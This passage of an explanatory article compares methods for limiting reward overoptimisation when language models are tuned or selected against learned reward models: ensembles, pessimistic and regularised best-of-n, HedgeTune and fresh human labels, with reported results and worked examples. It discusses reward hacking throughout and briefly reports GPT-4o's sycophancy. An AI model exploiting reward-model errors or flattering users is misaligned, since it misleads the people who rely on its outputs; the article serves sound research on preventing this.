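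The experiments used mathematics and science questions with known answers, so they needed no human or synthetic judge. On school mathematics problems with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n selection from 8,192 answers lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%. Pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%. Across three tasks and four reward models, pessimistic selection had the higher average in eight of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not significant.

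The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but left n at 8,192. A smaller n might have removed much of best-of-n's disadvantage. The researchers suspect that the differences were small because answers were either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal.

### Ensembles of reward models

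Penalties and pessimistic selection leave the proxy as it is. An ensemble replaces it with several reward models and combines their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways to do this:

- Take the mean of the scores.
- Take the lowest score, known as worst-case optimisation.
- Take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance between members, known as uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

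The mean offers limited protection, because one member with a large error can still raise it. Taking the lowest score is safer if, for every output, at least one member doesn't overrate it. The lowest score m(y) is then never above the true reward r(y). If ŷ has the highest m and y* is truly the best output, then r(ŷ) ≥ m(ŷ) ≥ m(y*), so

r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ r(y*) − m(y*)

The regret is at most the amount by which the most critical member underrates the best output. Optimisation can still lead to a worse answer under this condition, although *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* claims that it can't cause overoptimisation. For example, suppose two members score an answer worth 0.8 at 0.8 and 0.5, and both correctly score another answer at 0.6. Neither member overrates either answer, but the lowest scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so optimisation moves the system to the worse answer.

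The ensemble's members also need a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. If one member's scores are shifted down by five points, it will give the lowest score to nearly every output, and an ensemble that uses the lowest score will behave like that single model. Developers can avoid this by, for example, subtracting each member's average score on a sample of ordinary answers to the prompt.

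The greater difficulty, as with translation metrics, is that ensemble members may share errors. If each of three reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain trick and their errors are independent, the chance that all three overrate it is 0.1%. If they learned the error from the same data, the chance can be as high as 10%. Subtracting the variance doesn't help then, because members with the same error give similar scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members make similar errors.

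*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs less compute, a single reward model with three output layers, or heads. In long reinforcement learning runs with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the true score rose and then fell when the proxy was one ordinary reward model. The three-headed model largely avoided the fall and did about as well as three separate models. The heads share all other layers, so this result may also mean that the separate models were not very independent. The true score came from a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in the same family as the proxies, so it may share their errors.

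### Best-of-n with an MBR term

Other samples from the language model can provide a second criterion. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*. Their method adds an MBR term to best-of-n, so that the score of a candidate y becomes

s(y) + γ · (1/n) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

The sum runs over the n samples, and u measures how similar two outputs are. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large γ gives MBR decoding. The similarity term counts against outputs that the proxy scores highly but that are unlike the model's other samples. It needs no human data, but comparing every pair of samples takes up to n² similarity computations.

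In the earlier example, one output in 64 has a true reward of 0.1 and a proxy score of 0.9, while all the others have 0.8 on both. Suppose the ordinary outputs have similarity 1 to one another and 0 to the bad one. If the bad output appears once in the sample, its average similarity is 1/64, compared with 63/64 for the others. Any γ above about 0.10 is then enough to offset the bad output's higher proxy score, and γ = 0.2 raises the average true reward of best-of-64 from 0.36 to 0.80.

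However, the system would do the same calculation if the unusual output really were worth 0.9, and would then reject its best answer. The method assumes that unusual outputs with high scores are more often errors than improvements. It also can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share, and may reinforce it, because the similarity term favours whatever is common. It therefore suits translation or summarisation better than hard problems that the model rarely solves.

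### Tuning the strength of selection

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, keeps the proxy and looks for the point at which further optimisation stops helping. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores. From these it estimates r(u), the average true reward at proxy rank u. For best-of-n, setting the derivative of the average true reward with respect to n to zero gives

∫ r(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

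The solution, rounded to a whole number, is the recommended n. In the three-output example, the derivative is zero at n = 4.4, which rounds to the best value, 4.

The method also works for soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, favouring higher proxy scores. The strength of that preference is right when proxy rank and true reward have zero covariance under the resulting distribution, so that moving further up the ranking brings no gain on average. A third option, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If proxy scores are spread evenly, it comes within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the KL-penalised policy with the same average proxy score, so it gives nearly the effect of a KL penalty without training.

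The outputs with true scores must include the rare ones that cause the decline. In the three-output example, C makes up 2% of outputs, so a calibration set of 100 outputs contains no C 13% of the time. The estimated curve then rises for every n, and HedgeTune would find no stopping point. Problems that appear only at n = 10,000 come from roughly the top ten-thousandth of outputs, so finding them takes tens of thousands of scored outputs. Tuning can also pick the wrong value if the curve has more than one peak, which is possible despite the theorem behind the method.

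In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy exactly right except among the responses it ranked highest, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With the top 5% affected, tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. Tuning also found the peak in true reward in their earlier test of small proxies, where a reward model was the judge. They suggest getting true scores from a language model or a larger reward model, but the system is then tuned to a second proxy and inherits its errors.

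### Fresh human labels

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the tuned model's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Zhang and colleagues call this the standard remedy for overoptimisation, but say it is costly and slow. Retraining reduces the proxy's error on the outputs the system now produces. After each round, the tuned model becomes the new starting point for measuring error, so the next step begins at a divergence of zero.

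In the three-output example, the reward model has to learn that A is better than C. If people compare 1,000 random pairs from the original model, only about 20 contain both A and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards, people prefer A 62% of the time, so there is a 9% chance that most of the 20 labels favour C. Among 1,000 pairs of best-of-16 outputs, about 400 contain both, and a majority for C becomes extremely unlikely.

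Waiting too long to collect labels removes the advantage. By n = 300, the system returns C 99.8% of the time, and only about 5 of 1,000 pairs contain both outputs. It is therefore best to collect labels while the system still produces both good and bad outputs, or to include some older outputs in the comparisons.

The experiment by Razin and colleagues gives indirect support. A reward model trained on the language model's own answers ranked answers from that model more accurately than one trained on other models' answers. However, the labels came from a stronger reward model, and the experiment didn't cover repeated rounds of labelling.

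Fresh labels don't help if people reward the same fault again. OpenAI believes that users' thumbs-up clicks, though recent, contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated rounds can make the language model and its evaluator converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The method works when labellers can recognise the fault and judge outputs by the criterion the developer cares about.

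### Comparing the methods

The results below come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the methods. Two rows rely on worked examples instead of measurements.

| Method | Main assumption | Extra cost | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Proxy is reliable near the original model | Original model's probabilities | Same true reward as early stopping | Reward model |
| χ² penalty (χPO) | Original model covers good outputs | As for KL penalty | Best win rate 56.5%, against 55.8% for DPO; much less sensitive to settings | GPT-4o |
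| Pessimistic selection | As for χ² penalty | Many samples | Higher average accuracy than best-of-8,192 in 8 of 12 cases | Known answers |
| Ensemble | Members make different errors | Several reward models or heads | Less overoptimisation, but not none | Reward model for the three-headed design |
| MBR term | Unusual high scorers are mostly errors | Up to n² comparisons | 0.36 rises to 0.80 in a worked example | None |
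| HedgeTune | One peak, and true scores for rare outputs | A set of true scores | About 10% more true reward with the top 5% misranked | Constructed true reward |
| Fresh labels | People recognise the fault | Repeated labelling | 20 useful comparisons per 1,000 become 400 in a worked example | None |

None of the measured results in the table comes from human ratings. Where a reward model or GPT-4o judged the outputs, the method may have reduced only the errors that this judge can detect. The tests with known answers avoid this problem, but they don't cover tasks such as giving advice, where quality depends on people's opinions.

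No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared all these methods on the same models. The tests of χPO, pessimistic selection and HedgeTune described here come from the methods' developers. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of samples and human labels, including those used for tuning. For example, the true scores used to tune HedgeTune could instead be used to retrain the reward model, and it is unclear which use would improve the outputs more.
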